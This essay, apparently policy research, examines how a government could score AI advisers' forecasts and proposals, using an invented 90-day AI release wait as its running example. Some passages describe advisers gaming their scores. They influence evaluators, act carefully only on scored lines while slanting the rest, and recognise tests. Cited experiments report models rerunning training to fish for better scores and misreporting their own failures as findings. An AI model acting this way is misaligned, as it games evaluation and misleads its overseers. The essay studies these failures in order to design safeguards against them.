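Suppose the adviser could gain 0.02 by getting the wait rejected, and the payment ranges from 0 to 1, so L is 1. An uninfluenced evaluator would list a severe flaw with 60% probability, but the actual one does so with 63% probability, so ε is 0.03. The gain from honesty must then exceed 0.02 + 2 × 1 × 0.03 = 0.08.

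The factor of 2 arises because a bad evaluator can both hurt an honest adviser and help a dishonest one. Suppose an adviser earns 1 for correctly predicting a verdict that should be equally likely to go either way, but a biased evaluator returns "severe" 53% of the time. An adviser who answers "not severe" can expect to earn 0.47, while one who panders to the bias by answering "severe" can expect 0.53. A bias of 0.03 therefore creates a gap of 0.06 between two answers that should be worth the same.

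A required gain of 0.08 is large for a Brier score. Misstating a forecast by e worsens the score by e² on average, so the condition guarantees honesty only against misstatements of more than 28 percentage points. Smaller misstatements won't necessarily benefit the adviser, because the condition covers the worst case. In one of Della Penna's examples, which uses Brier payments, an adviser who can shift the probability of a verdict by three percentage points gains only 0.0009 by doing so.

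### What higher stakes can and cannot fix

If the gain from honesty is 0.07, the condition fails because the requirement is 0.08, of which 0.06 is the evaluator's part and 0.02 is the adviser's interest in the decision. If the government triples every payment, the gain rises to 0.21 and the evaluator's part rises to 0.18, but the adviser's interest stays at 0.02. The requirement is then 0.20, so honesty becomes the adviser's better option.

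If the gain is only 0.05, tripling the payments increases the shortfall from 0.03 to 0.05, because the gain rises to 0.15 but the requirement rises to 0.20. Higher stakes raise the reward for influencing the evaluator as fast as they raise the reward for honesty. They can outweigh an outside interest in the decision only because that interest stays the same size. Della Penna notes that they may not if the interest grows too, as it would for a supplier whose contract expands with the budget.

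The government therefore has to reduce the influence itself. One way is to send randomly chosen reports to an uninfluenced evaluator. With a gain of 0.05, it would have to do this more than half the time, since that cuts ε below 0.015 and the requirement below 0.05. The adviser must not be able to predict or affect which reports go to that evaluator, or it will misreport only where the chance is low. Experiments can show that a report influences its evaluator, but they can't establish that the influence is small enough. To establish that, the government has to restrict what reaches the evaluator or add randomness to the verdicts.

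Separate labels also preserve the reward for honesty when there are many advisers. Suppose 21 advisers each have a 70% chance of judging some fact correctly, and the government follows the majority. If it pays everyone according to whether the majority was right, one adviser's report matters only when the other 20 split evenly, which happens 3% of the time, so honesty is worth at most 3% of the payment. If it instead pays each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the other 20, honesty is worth about 37% of the payment. As with the other ways of scoring forecasts without outcomes, advisers would also be paid for agreeing when they share a mistake.

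Della Penna's result is a theorem, and nobody has yet measured these quantities for a government's advisers. The design also doesn't ensure that the evaluator is right, or stop one company from running several advisers under different names. When the government follows the advice and sees the result of only one option, it still needs a remedy such as a lottery or joint scoring.

### How many forecasts does a score need?

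The fairest way to compare two advisers is to give them the same questions and calculate the difference between their Brier scores on each one. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains that this can reveal a small, consistent advantage that separate margins of error would hide.

Suppose one adviser is better by 0.01 on average, which is what an error of ten percentage points costs. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of their average over n independent questions is 0.10/√n. For the advantage to equal two standard errors,

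n = (2 × 0.10 / 0.01)² = 400

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) reaches the same figure by comparing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always ten percentage points off. On questions with even odds, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of winning after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

Even with 400 questions, a test would detect the advantage only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 800 questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that an AI system whose forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 points needs 1,392 questions to show an advantage of 0.01 over the market, or 348 to show one of 0.02.

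The invented memo produces four scored forecasts if the government decides to wait, so 400 would take 100 memos. An AI adviser could write those in a day, but the government doesn't face 100 decisions like this one, and the questions would still take years to resolve.

The questions would also be related. If AI progresses faster than expected, that affects the flaws, the foreign rivals and the incidents all at once. When every pair of score differences has a correlation of ρ, n questions are worth only

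n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 400 questions are worth 19, and no number of questions is worth more than 20. An adviser would then have to be better by about 0.046 for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Scoring related questions together also rewards gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting American politics before a presidential election with even odds. A forecaster who treats one result as certain has a 50% chance of doing very well on every question that depends on it, and a much better chance of coming first than an honest rival. A government that hired the best scorer of 20 AI advisers might therefore be hiring the luckiest gambler. MacKay, who once won a 64-match football forecasting contest by 0.002, attributes that win to luck. The paper recommends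 testing over several separate periods, because the same gamble is unlikely to succeed every time. MacKay adds that rewards should be proportional to the score, since a prize for first place encourages people who are behind to exaggerate.

### Choosing easy questions

Advisers who choose their own questions can improve their scores without learning anything new. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip questions with probabilities between 20% and 80%.

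If every probability in the memo is right and the government adopts the wait, the four forecasts have an expected average score of 0.18. The adviser could cut this to 0.07 by leaving out the three indicators. The adviser's record would then look much better, but the government would lose its forecasts about flaws, evasion and foreign rivals.

Adjusting scores for difficulty reduces this incentive. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median on the same question at the time, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses ForecastBench's adjustment for the market price. Such scores can still reward being selective about which questions to answer. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and you know that it won't happen, your forecast of zero beats the crowd by only 0.0025, so answering could lower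 your average lead over the crowd. Where there is no crowd or market, a government could use other AI advisers' forecasts as the baseline.

A simpler remedy is for someone other than the adviser to pick the questions and require an answer to each. The adviser can still suggest questions. If it skips a required question, the government can give it a middling score, much as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used the median score to fill in the days before a forecaster's first answer.

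The choice of questions still affects the results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on 750 questions about a simulated strategy game. Always answering 50% beat the average model by 0.066 Brier points when every question counted equally, but by 0.047 after a correction for how the organisers selected the questions. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so rankings may be more reliable than scores.

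The Brier score also gives little weight to rare disasters. If the true risk of an incident with the wait is 8%, an adviser that says 16% loses 0.0064, less than the 0.01 it would lose by saying 35% instead of 25% about foreign rivals. The logarithmic score penalizes overstating the incident risk more heavily, at 0.028 against 0.023 for the error about rivals. A government worried about disasters could use that score, or report accuracy on rare events separately.

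### Good forecasts and bad recommendations

An adviser can forecast well and still recommend the wrong action. Xu and colleagues mention that the M6 forecasting competition highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a trial in which six AI models traded with real money for 57 days. Each lost between 16% and 31% on one prediction market, while losses on another averaged 1.1%. This large difference between platforms suggests that the results depended on more than forecasting. A trader with accurate probabilities can still lose money by betting too much or at the wrong time.

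The memo's recommendation depends on how much the government values what it would gain and lose. Suppose the government counts an incident as a loss of 100, and that the wait would lower the chance of an incident from 16% to 8%, as forecast. If the wait causes other losses of 5, the expected loss is 13 with the wait and 16 without it, so the government should adopt the wait. If those other losses are 10, the expected loss with the wait is 18, so the government should not adopt it. Officials can catch a recommendation that doesn't follow from the forecasts by writing down their own values beforehand, working out the best option themselves, and asking the adviser to explain any disagreement.

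The recommendation can sometimes be scored directly. When an outcome doesn't depend on the government's choice, Della Penna suggests paying the adviser whatever the recommended action would have been worth given that outcome. For example, testers could examine a model for 90 days regardless of how long the legal wait was. Suppose catching a severe flaw adds 100 points, each day of waiting subtracts 0.5, and the testers find the flaw on day 50. A recommendation of 14 days then scores −7, one of 60 days scores 70, and one of 90 days scores 55. The adviser gets its score even if the government ignores the recommendation. This method can't score the memo's advice on preventing incidents, because the risk of an incident depends on whether the government adopts the wait.

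### Behaving well only where there are marks

An AI adviser that can tell which lines will be scored could be careful in those lines and careless or slanted in the rest. In the memo, it could give accurate forecasts while understating the importance of foreign rivals. Della Penna's condition doesn't prevent this, because it covers only what the payment depends on.

A government can make it harder for an AI adviser to predict which parts of its memo will be scored. After the adviser submits the memo, the government could pick several lines at random and ask for forecasts based on them. It could also ask for two memos on the same question, telling the adviser in one case that nothing will be scored, and compare them. This comparison would not catch an adviser that recognised the test.

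For lines of the memo that never resolve, the government can have people review the reasoning. In *Better Together*, 15 raters used a checklist of American intelligence standards to grade 64 analytical reports. Individual ratings were unreliable, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent, and the study recommends using at least three raters. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, as with the research ideas whose scores as written proposals barely predicted how well they turned out.

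Reviewing every memo would be expensive, so the government might review a random one in ten. If a slanted argument is worth 0.02 to the adviser and reviewers notice it half the time, the penalty must exceed 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.40 to deter it. The reviewers must also distinguish a slant from an honest disagreement about values, or they will punish honest advisers too.

### From short questions to long ones

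An AI adviser's good record over a few months is only weak evidence about its advice for 2050. Paleka and colleagues find little evidence that good results on current benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general. They also warn that training a model on past questions in date order teaches it to forecast over short periods. A forecaster can do well on short-term questions by knowing the latest news and assuming that most things will stay the same, which helps much less over 25 years.

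A good score on short-term questions should count for less if advisers who are bad at long-term forecasting often get one too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that an adviser is good at long-term forecasting. If 80% of good long-term forecasters do well on short-term questions, but so do 60% of the others, a good score raises that chance only to 36%. If only 20% of the others did well, it would rise to 63%. Nobody has the long-term results needed to know whether 60% or 20% is closer to the truth. With the 60% figure, a bad score would lower the chance from 30% to 18%, so short-term questions would be more useful for ruling advisers out than for recommending them.

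## Does scoring forecasts reward anyone for finding a better option?

An adviser can forecast every option on a list perfectly and still leave the government with a poor choice, because the forecasts only rank what somebody has already proposed. Suppose the government has two goals for the end of 2028: no serious AI incident, and no foreign company in the lead. With no wait it has a 40% chance of achieving both, and with the 90-day wait 45%. Nobody has suggested a wait that ends early if the model passes an outside test. That option would have a 70% chance, because developers of safe models would lose little time and would have a reason to prepare for the test. (These numbers are invented.)

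Perfect forecasts of the two listed options can stop the government from picking the worse one, which improves its chances by at most five percentage points. Adding the third option can improve its chances by another 25 points. The government still needs a decent forecast to recognise that the third option is better, but ordinary forecasting scores don't reward anyone for thinking of it.

Proposing a better option can even worsen the adviser's score. On the 90-day wait, an honest adviser expects a Brier score of 0.2475. If a new option had a 60% chance of success, but the adviser's forecast was off by 15 percentage points because the option was unfamiliar, the expected score would be 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.15² = 0.2625. That is worse, so an adviser who cared only about the score would not mention the new option.

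### How often is a good option missing?

Managers often consider only one option. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) studied 356 decisions in American and Canadian organisations by interviewing the people involved and following each decision for two years. Managers developed several options in fewer than 20% of the decisions. When they did, 70% of the decisions succeeded, compared with 56% when they did not.

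One air-conditioning manufacturer accepted a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing a key part, a "heat wheel". It looked for a suitable material for eight years without finding one. The chief executive never looked for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. A good forecaster might have warned early on that the heat wheel would fail and saved the company years of work, but the company would still have needed another product.

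Nutt also recorded where the options came from:

| How managers found an option | Decisions | Still in use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Took up a ready-made solution | 223 | 55% |
| Copied one other organisation | 25 | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several organisations | 21 | 71% |
| Searched once among suppliers or consultants | 34 | 63% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |
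| Designed something new | 44 | 63% |

These figures don't show that looking for more options causes success. Managers with more time or an easier problem may have searched more widely and also found it easier to carry out what they chose. Success meant only that the organisation put the decision to use, so a completed merger counted as a success even if it lost money. Nutt mentions that managers can use a second option to show the merits of the one they already prefer, so some of the gain could come from persuading colleagues rather than from finding anything better. Many new ideas are bad, and designing something new did no better than a single search.

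People also overlook options in their own lives. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, on decisions where the full set of options wasn't obvious, people identified fewer than half of their options. If the missing options are as good on average as the listed ones, the best option is more likely to be missing than listed. This overstates the chance that it's missing if people tend to think of their best options first.

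Siebert and Keeney also tested prompts for finding more options, and their title suggests starting from objectives. An official who starts from "fewer incidents, without losing months to foreign rivals" seems more likely to think of a wait that ends early than one who starts from "90 days or nothing". *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* describes three experiments on a related task, listing what you want from a decision. People did better when researchers gave them category names to think about, or challenged them to improve their lists and warned that important items were missing. A government could easily try the same warning on an AI adviser.

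### What AI systems come up with

The evidence on AI systems as a source of options is mixed, and nearly all of it is about research ideas. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

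Epoch has also measured invention directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models, each given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, could invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It compared their gains with those from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, seemingly by copying earlier methods. On a generous reading, the improvement was 35% of the human paper's gain, but the method also slowed training down. Correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%, so the choice of baseline changed the measured value of the same invention by more than half.

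Models did much better in a test of study design. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a method for answering it. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but preferred the designs of almost all the leading models released in 2026 to his. The models' questions were mostly no better than Snyder's, although the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good.

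Like a policy option, a study design is a way of reaching a stated goal, so this result suggests that current models could contribute good options once a government has said what it wants. But the graders saw only proposals, and as with the research ideas discussed earlier, a high score may be a poor guide to the results. Hall and Myers also note how quickly AI is solving difficult open problems in mathematics, where a proof can be checked whoever thought of it. Nobody can check a policy option in that way before the government chooses it.

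Later events can supply a kind of check. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent papers on a machine-learning topic and asked for five research ideas. They repeated this for 52 topics and 12 monthly cut-off dates, then had another model judge whether papers from roughly the next four months matched the ideas. Given a summary of recent work, Qwen2.5-14B, a small and fairly old model, produced at least one matching idea 95% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4.1.

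This score rewards anticipating what other people will do, not improving on it. Even an excellent idea gets no credit if nobody else would have had it for years, while an idea that ten laboratories are already working on is likely to get full credit, though the field would lose little without the model's suggestion. The score also favors vague ideas, since the broadest matched a later paper 41% of the time and the most specific 21%. Li and colleagues stress that a match doesn't measure scientific value. If advice on AI policy were scored this way, an adviser could score well by suggesting whatever legislators were already drafting.

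### Opening the list to everyone

Under Hanson's scheme, anyone could propose an option for a fee of perhaps $100,000, repaid tenfold if the market approves it. An engineer whom no minister would have consulted could then propose the early-ending wait, while the fee would deter anyone who thought their option had less than a 10% chance of approval. Some crypto organisations already take proposals from outsiders.

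Traders judge the improvement here against what they expect if the market rejects the proposal. But every proposal that passes earns the same reward, whether it adds five points or 30. Someone who had thought of the early-ending wait could exploit this by proposing weaker versions first. Going from 40% to 70% in five-point steps would take six proposals and earn six rewards. The main deterrent would be the risk that a rival sees the first version and proposes the best one.

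The baseline also depends on what traders think other people will propose. Suppose they see an even chance that, if the market rejects the 90-day wait, somebody will soon propose an option with a 70% chance of success. If nobody does, the chance stays at 40%. The overall chance of success after rejection is then 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, so the market rejects the 90-day wait, which has a 45% chance. Rejecting it is sensible if the better proposal is in fact likely to come and adopting the wait would get in its way. If traders are wrong and no better proposal comes, the government is left with the 40% chance, and the person who proposed the wait loses the fee even though it was a modest improvement.

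### Paying for the improvement

A government could instead pay proposers in proportion to how much they improve its prospects. It would see the result of only the option it chose, so it would have to measure the improvement as a difference between forecasts, and the payment would depend on who made the forecasts.

An adviser who forecasts their own proposal has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the government pays $20 for each percentage point of forecast improvement and fines the adviser $10,000 times their Brier score. Overstating a forecast by e gains the adviser 2,000e and loses them 10,000e² on average, so they do best with

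e = 2,000 / (2 × 10,000) = 0.10

They would then present an option with a 42% chance of success as having a 52% chance, and the government would choose it over the 90-day wait, which has a 45% chance. Raising the fine shrinks the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Separate forecasters with no share in the reward would be safer, unless they were copies of the model that made the proposal. The reason for this exception is that the models in Hong's November test preferred their own output to better human work.

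Even when forecasts are honest, rewarding a proposal requires a baseline to compare it with. The early-ending wait is 30 points better than no wait and 25 points better than the 90-day wait. If another adviser has already proposed something similar with a 68% chance, the early-ending wait is only two points better than what the government would otherwise have chosen. That two-point gain is the best measure of what the proposal adds to the list. But if two advisers independently submit the same idea, each would earn nothing, because removing either submission leaves the list as good as before. The government could give the whole reward to whoever filed first, but people would then rush to file half-finished ideas. An adviser who helped write the original list could also leave out a good option and sell it to the government later.

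Paying for success avoids the need for a baseline. The payment described earlier, a bonus of 1 for success minus the Brier score, is worth 0.45² = 0.20 to an honest adviser if the government imposes the 90-day wait and 0.70² = 0.49 if it imposes the early-ending wait. So this payment rewards finding a better option, which a pure forecasting score doesn't. It also pays 0.20 to an adviser with no ideas. If several advisers are paid this way, each gains as much from somebody else's idea as from their own, so they might all wait for someone else to find one.

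### A hundred cheap proposals

AI systems can produce options so easily that a government may not need to reward anyone for finding them. It could ask for 100 and use forecasts to find the best. Forecasting skill would then be much more useful than it is with two options, because there are more to choose from.

Suppose the true chances of success of 100 proposals average 45%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A government that picked at random would get a 45% chance on average, and one that used perfect forecasts to pick the best proposal would get about 70%. If the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of ten points, the proposal with the highest forecast will have a true chance of about 63%. That is still a large gain, but its forecast will be about 80%, because picking the highest forecast favors proposals with lucky errors as well as good ones. A proposer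 paid according to that forecast would be paid for 35 points of improvement when the real gain was 18.

In a worse case, all 100 proposals are equally good, each with a true chance of 45%. The best-looking one would then have a forecast of about 70%, the same as an accurate forecast for the early-ending wait, and the government would have gained nothing. In Owen and Bye's test, both models similarly reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

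The government can correct for this by getting a new forecast of the winner from someone who hasn't seen the original. If the new forecaster's errors are independent, the new forecast will average 63% in the first case and 45% in the second.

The gain also depends on how different the proposals are. If the 100 are minor variations on ten ideas, then even with perfect forecasts, the best option would have only about a 60% chance, not 70%. The models tend to reuse existing ideas, which limits the gain, and asking for 1,000 proposals wouldn't necessarily fix that.

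Cheap AI proposals might be most useful as a baseline for rewarding people. The government could first collect options from several models and publish the list, then pay only for proposals that weren't on it and that independent forecasters rated above every option on it. Somebody would still have to decide whether a proposal was already on the list. If the list included "a flexible waiting period informed by testing", it's debatable whether the engineer's early-ending wait would count as new. In an earlier exercise by Li and colleagues, eight people judged whether research ideas matched later papers, and their agreement was only 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Vague entries would make such disputes more common, and a long enough list of them could leave almost no proposals eligible for payment.

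## What is lost when the outcomes and the framing are fixed in advance?

A government can choose badly even when the best option is on its list, if it asks for forecasts of the wrong outcomes. Someone has to choose the outcomes before anyone makes a forecast, and any they leave out play no part in the comparison.

Sometimes nobody thinks of an important outcome. Suppose a government compares the 90-day wait with no wait only by the risk of a serious AI incident, which is 8% with the wait and 16% without it. The agency can lengthen the wait, so officials could use it to hold back some companies and favour another. Say this raises the chance that one company gains unaccountable control of the most powerful AI from 5% to 15%. If the government counts either event as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 8 + 15 = 23 with the wait and 16 + 5 = 21 without it. The incident forecasts could be perfect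 and the government would still choose wrongly. (These numbers are invented, as are those for the wait below.)

Other aims are familiar but hard to measure, such as giving the public a real say in how AI develops. A government could count consultation meetings, but officials can hold meetings and ignore what they hear, and a target for meetings would encourage that. Futarchy has this problem with every such aim at once, because it relies on a single measure of national welfare.

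A third possibility is that the government has misunderstood the problem. The case for the wait assumes that developers need more time to find flaws. If they already find the flaws and release the models anyway, more time will change little, and the government should be asking about penalties. Forecasts might show almost the same risk for waits of 14 and 90 days, which would suggest the mistake but wouldn't identify the real problem.

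### Paying an adviser to name the outcomes that matter

A missing outcome is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a government can add it as soon as somebody mentions it. Hudson and colleagues study how to reward advisers for mentioning only the outcomes that would change a decision. In their example, a company can keep its old software or deploy an update. It values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

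| | Exceeds target (10) | Meets target (9) | Minor failure (5) | Major failure (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| Update | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The company should keep the old software. If an adviser merges the first two results into "success", the company treats them as equally likely and values success at 9.5. The old software still leads by 7.90 to 7.38. If the adviser also merges the two failures, the company also treats these as equally likely and values failure at 2.5, and the update leads by 7.75 to 7.40. The merged figures don't show that most of the update's failures would be major.

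Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can reliably get a single adviser to provide the right amount of detail, unless the company can specify in advance how it would respond to every forecast. For some companies, no detail would change the decision, so the shortest list is the right answer and must get the best score. But an adviser can then give that list to every company, including those that need more detail. A company that needed more won't discover the omission later, because it sees the results of only one system.

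The solution is to pay a second adviser for finding a missing detail. Adviser 1 proposes a list of outcomes, and adviser 2 may split any of them further. Let S₁ and S₂ measure how simple the two lists are, from 0 to 1. Adviser 1 receives 2S₁ − S₂, minus a penalty of 4 if the extra detail changes the decision. Adviser 2 receives the opposite amount. If lists of one, two, three and four outcomes have simplicity 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the scores are as follows:

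| Adviser 1's list | Adviser 2's best reply | Adviser 1's score |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome covering everything | Splits it into success and failure | −3.0 |
| Success, failure | Splits failure into minor and major | −3.2 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Adds nothing | 0.4 |
| All four results | Adds nothing | 0.2 |

Adviser 1 does best with the three outcomes the company needs. In the waiting example, adviser 2 would earn the bonus for adding the outcome "one company gains unaccountable control", because adding it reverses the decision.

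In the first row of the table, everything is merged, so the two systems look identical and the company keeps the old software, as its rule for ties requires. Adviser 2 then earns the bonus for a split that makes the company choose wrongly. A second version of the scheme lets adviser 1 reply by splitting failure again, which restores the right decision and cancels the penalty. That version rewards the shortest list that leads to the right choice, and here that list contains no information. A government that has to justify its decision should therefore prefer the first version.

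### Pixels and program tests

Hudson and colleagues first tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained one model to choose which pixels to show a second model, the judge, which had to identify the digit. The first model learned to reveal an average of 35 of the 784 pixels, and the judge was right 98.6% of the time.

Their second experiment is closer to giving advice. A model saw a short programming problem and two attempted solutions, then proposed tests to help a judge choose between them. The judge saw the tests but not the code. When the researchers asked only for tests, Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on a few relevant ones, it proposed just under two, but the tests were less useful to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Explaining the two-adviser rewards and telling Opus 5 to maximise its score gave a better combination of accuracy and brevity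 than the ordinary prompts.

No second adviser challenged Opus 5, so this result shows only that it understood what the rules would reward. The researchers also trained eight open models with real rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, while the smallest ended up proposing considerably more. Accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight. All of this involved short programs, where the researchers could run further tests to see which solution was better, but nobody can check a decision about the wait that way.

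The method also takes the options and the decision-maker's values as given. An adviser earns the bonus only if the new detail would change the decision, so there is no reward for naming an outcome that officials ought to care about but don't. The advisers can't name a danger that neither has thought of. The theory assumes that the advisers share the same beliefs. If the government wants forecasts as well as a list of outcomes, the scheme adds Hudson's method of scoring two advisers against each other, which also depends on shared beliefs.

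### People overlook about half of their own aims

If we take the government's values as given, we assume that officials can say what they value. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested whether people can do this for their own decisions. Business students wrote down every objective that mattered to them, then ticked all the relevant ones on a longer list the researchers had prepared.

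| Decision | People | Relevant objectives they had thought of | Relevant objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive programme | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The third group was making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of. In the second group, 35% had missed the objective they later ranked first.

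Some people may have ticked objectives only because they looked sensible. The high importance ratings make this less likely, but people might have rated objectives highly for the same reason. Bond and colleagues also have no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions.

Keeney got similar results at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions, without using a ready-made list. He interviewed 12 executives about the company's aims and let them revise their answers. Together they named 39 objectives, but the average executive named only 14, and just one named more than half. The executives agreed that the combined list represented the company's aims.

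Combining several people's lists therefore helps, as do the warnings and challenges described earlier. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, people who only reviewed their lists added 0.55 objectives on average, while those who got a warning and a challenge to add at least nine added 4.87. Across the prompts, people rated the additions as highly as their original objectives. Showing people four sample objectives at the start didn't help them list more, and may have made them overlook others. Officials should probably write their own lists before reading one from an AI adviser.

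### Problems without a settled description

A longer list of objectives won't resolve a disagreement about what the problem is. Rittel and Webber argue in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that such disagreement is unavoidable in social policy. They call policy problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science has learned to solve. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, because what you need to know about it depends on how you would try to solve it. A diverse society also has no undisputed public good by which to judge solutions.

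The 90-day wait fits this account quite well, because people assume part of an answer when they choose their questions. Someone who favours a wait will ask how long it takes to find a flaw, while someone who would rather break up the largest AI companies will ask how concentrated the industry is.

If Rittel and Webber are right, forecasts can't establish which description is correct. But a government can ask questions based on several descriptions without first choosing between them:

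| What the problem might be | Event by the end of 2028 | Chance with the wait | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers lack time to find flaws | A serious AI incident occurs | 8% | 16% |
| Competition makes developers cut corners | A leading developer shortens its published testing period | 25% | 50% |
| Too few people control powerful AI | One company earns over half of the industry's annual revenue | 30% | 20% |

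The wait looks good under the first two descriptions and bad under the third, so people who disagree only about the first two can still agree on the wait. The forecasts have narrowed the argument to how much the third description matters, but they can't settle that question.

Later work in policy studies also gives some support for breaking problems into parts. *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018) rejects the idea of wicked problems and attributes the difficulty to political distance between the people involved. Officials make progress by opening some sub-questions and closing others until they have partial answers they can act on. This fails when people insist on staying politically far apart, as they might over AI. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who thought that few if any policy problems had all the features of a wicked one.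 This finding is a weaker objection to the idea of wicked problems than it sounds, because a problem can lack a settled description without having every other feature.

Treating one fixed set of questions as the whole problem would therefore be a mistake, but officials could keep revising the set without contradicting Rittel and Webber's argument. Revision makes scoring harder, because an adviser could lobby to drop the questions that were going badly. The government can prevent this by adding new questions while still scoring the old ones.

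### The reasoning behind a number

Two advisers can agree on every forecast and still disagree about why. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the risk of an incident at 8% with the 90-day wait and 16% without it. Ana thinks the wait works because testers find flaws, while Ben thinks it's because the wait slows everyone down. The government then considers ending the wait early for models that pass an outside test. Ana expects the risk to stay near 8%, but Ben expects it to rise towards 16%. A probability alone omits the forecaster's view of what causes what, which the government needs whenever the plan changes.

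Two conditional questions can reveal the difference. Suppose both advisers see a 60% chance that testers will find a severe flaw during the wait. Ana puts the risk of an incident at 4% if they find one and 14% if they don't, because she thinks the flaws exist either way. Ben puts it at 8% in both cases. Ana's overall forecast is also 8% (0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 14%).

Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, proposes using such questions to map people's models. Each person builds something like the conditional trees described earlier, with further levels for whatever influences each event. Two people can compare maps to find the events behind their disagreement, or put their own probabilities on each other's maps.

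Answering these questions can change the forecast itself. In one example, somebody first gives the outcome a 10% chance, then 13% after considering a related event. The software in the conditional-tree study asked people to fix inconsistent answers, whereas Molly counts such a shift as evidence that the event is informative. But if somebody drifted from 10% to 13% while thinking about an irrelevant event, that event would still score 1.4% of the maximum value of information, about the same as the superforecasters' score for the question on extinction-level pathogens.

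A harder problem is that people often think in different terms. Molly imagines two people, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun sees two questions as nearly the same because he thinks both depend on how competent institutions are, while Bernice has a separate explanation for each. One shared map would misrepresent at least one of them, so the proposal is to have each forecast the events on the other's map. That could reveal where they differ, but if a question makes sense mainly in Arjun's terms, Bernice may only be able to guess.

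The evidence for the method is slight. At a 2023 forecasting event, half the people in a room wrote questions that might help with a harder one, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged those questions alongside some from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which, and on average found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small and didn't examine whether comparing maps improves forecasts or decisions.

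### What writing a question can reveal

Ordinary memos also omit outcomes and rest on disputed descriptions, and their omissions are harder to notice. An adviser can write that waiting "may concentrate power" without anybody asking what that means. To turn the worry into a forecasting question, somebody has to decide whether it is about a company's revenue, its computing power, or a court's ability to stop it.

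Before anyone makes a forecast, officials can test the draft question on imagined cases. Would the worry have come true if one company earned 60% of the industry's revenue but obeyed every court and regulator? Would it have come true if a company with 20% of the revenue could ignore them? Someone who answers no to the first and yes to the second cares about accountability, which a question about revenue doesn't measure. If two officials give different answers, they have been using the same phrase for different aims.

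Breaking a strategic question into parts can be useful even if the forecasts turn out to be poor. As Molly observes, people find it much easier to correct a flawed model than to produce their own, so even a bad breakdown can help them work out what they want. But it helps only with aims that somebody has thought of. Officials may also keep a question about revenue because it is easy to resolve, and gradually forget that they were worried about accountability.

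Some aims cannot be written as forecasting questions, but officials can still work out how much those aims would have to matter to change the decision. In the earlier example, where an incident counted as a loss of 100, the expected loss was 3 lower with the wait than without it. Suppose officials also fear that an agency deciding in private would give the public less say over AI. A difference of 3 is equivalent to a three-percentage-point change in the risk of an incident, so they should reject the wait only if they would accept a rise of more than three points in that risk to protect the public's say.
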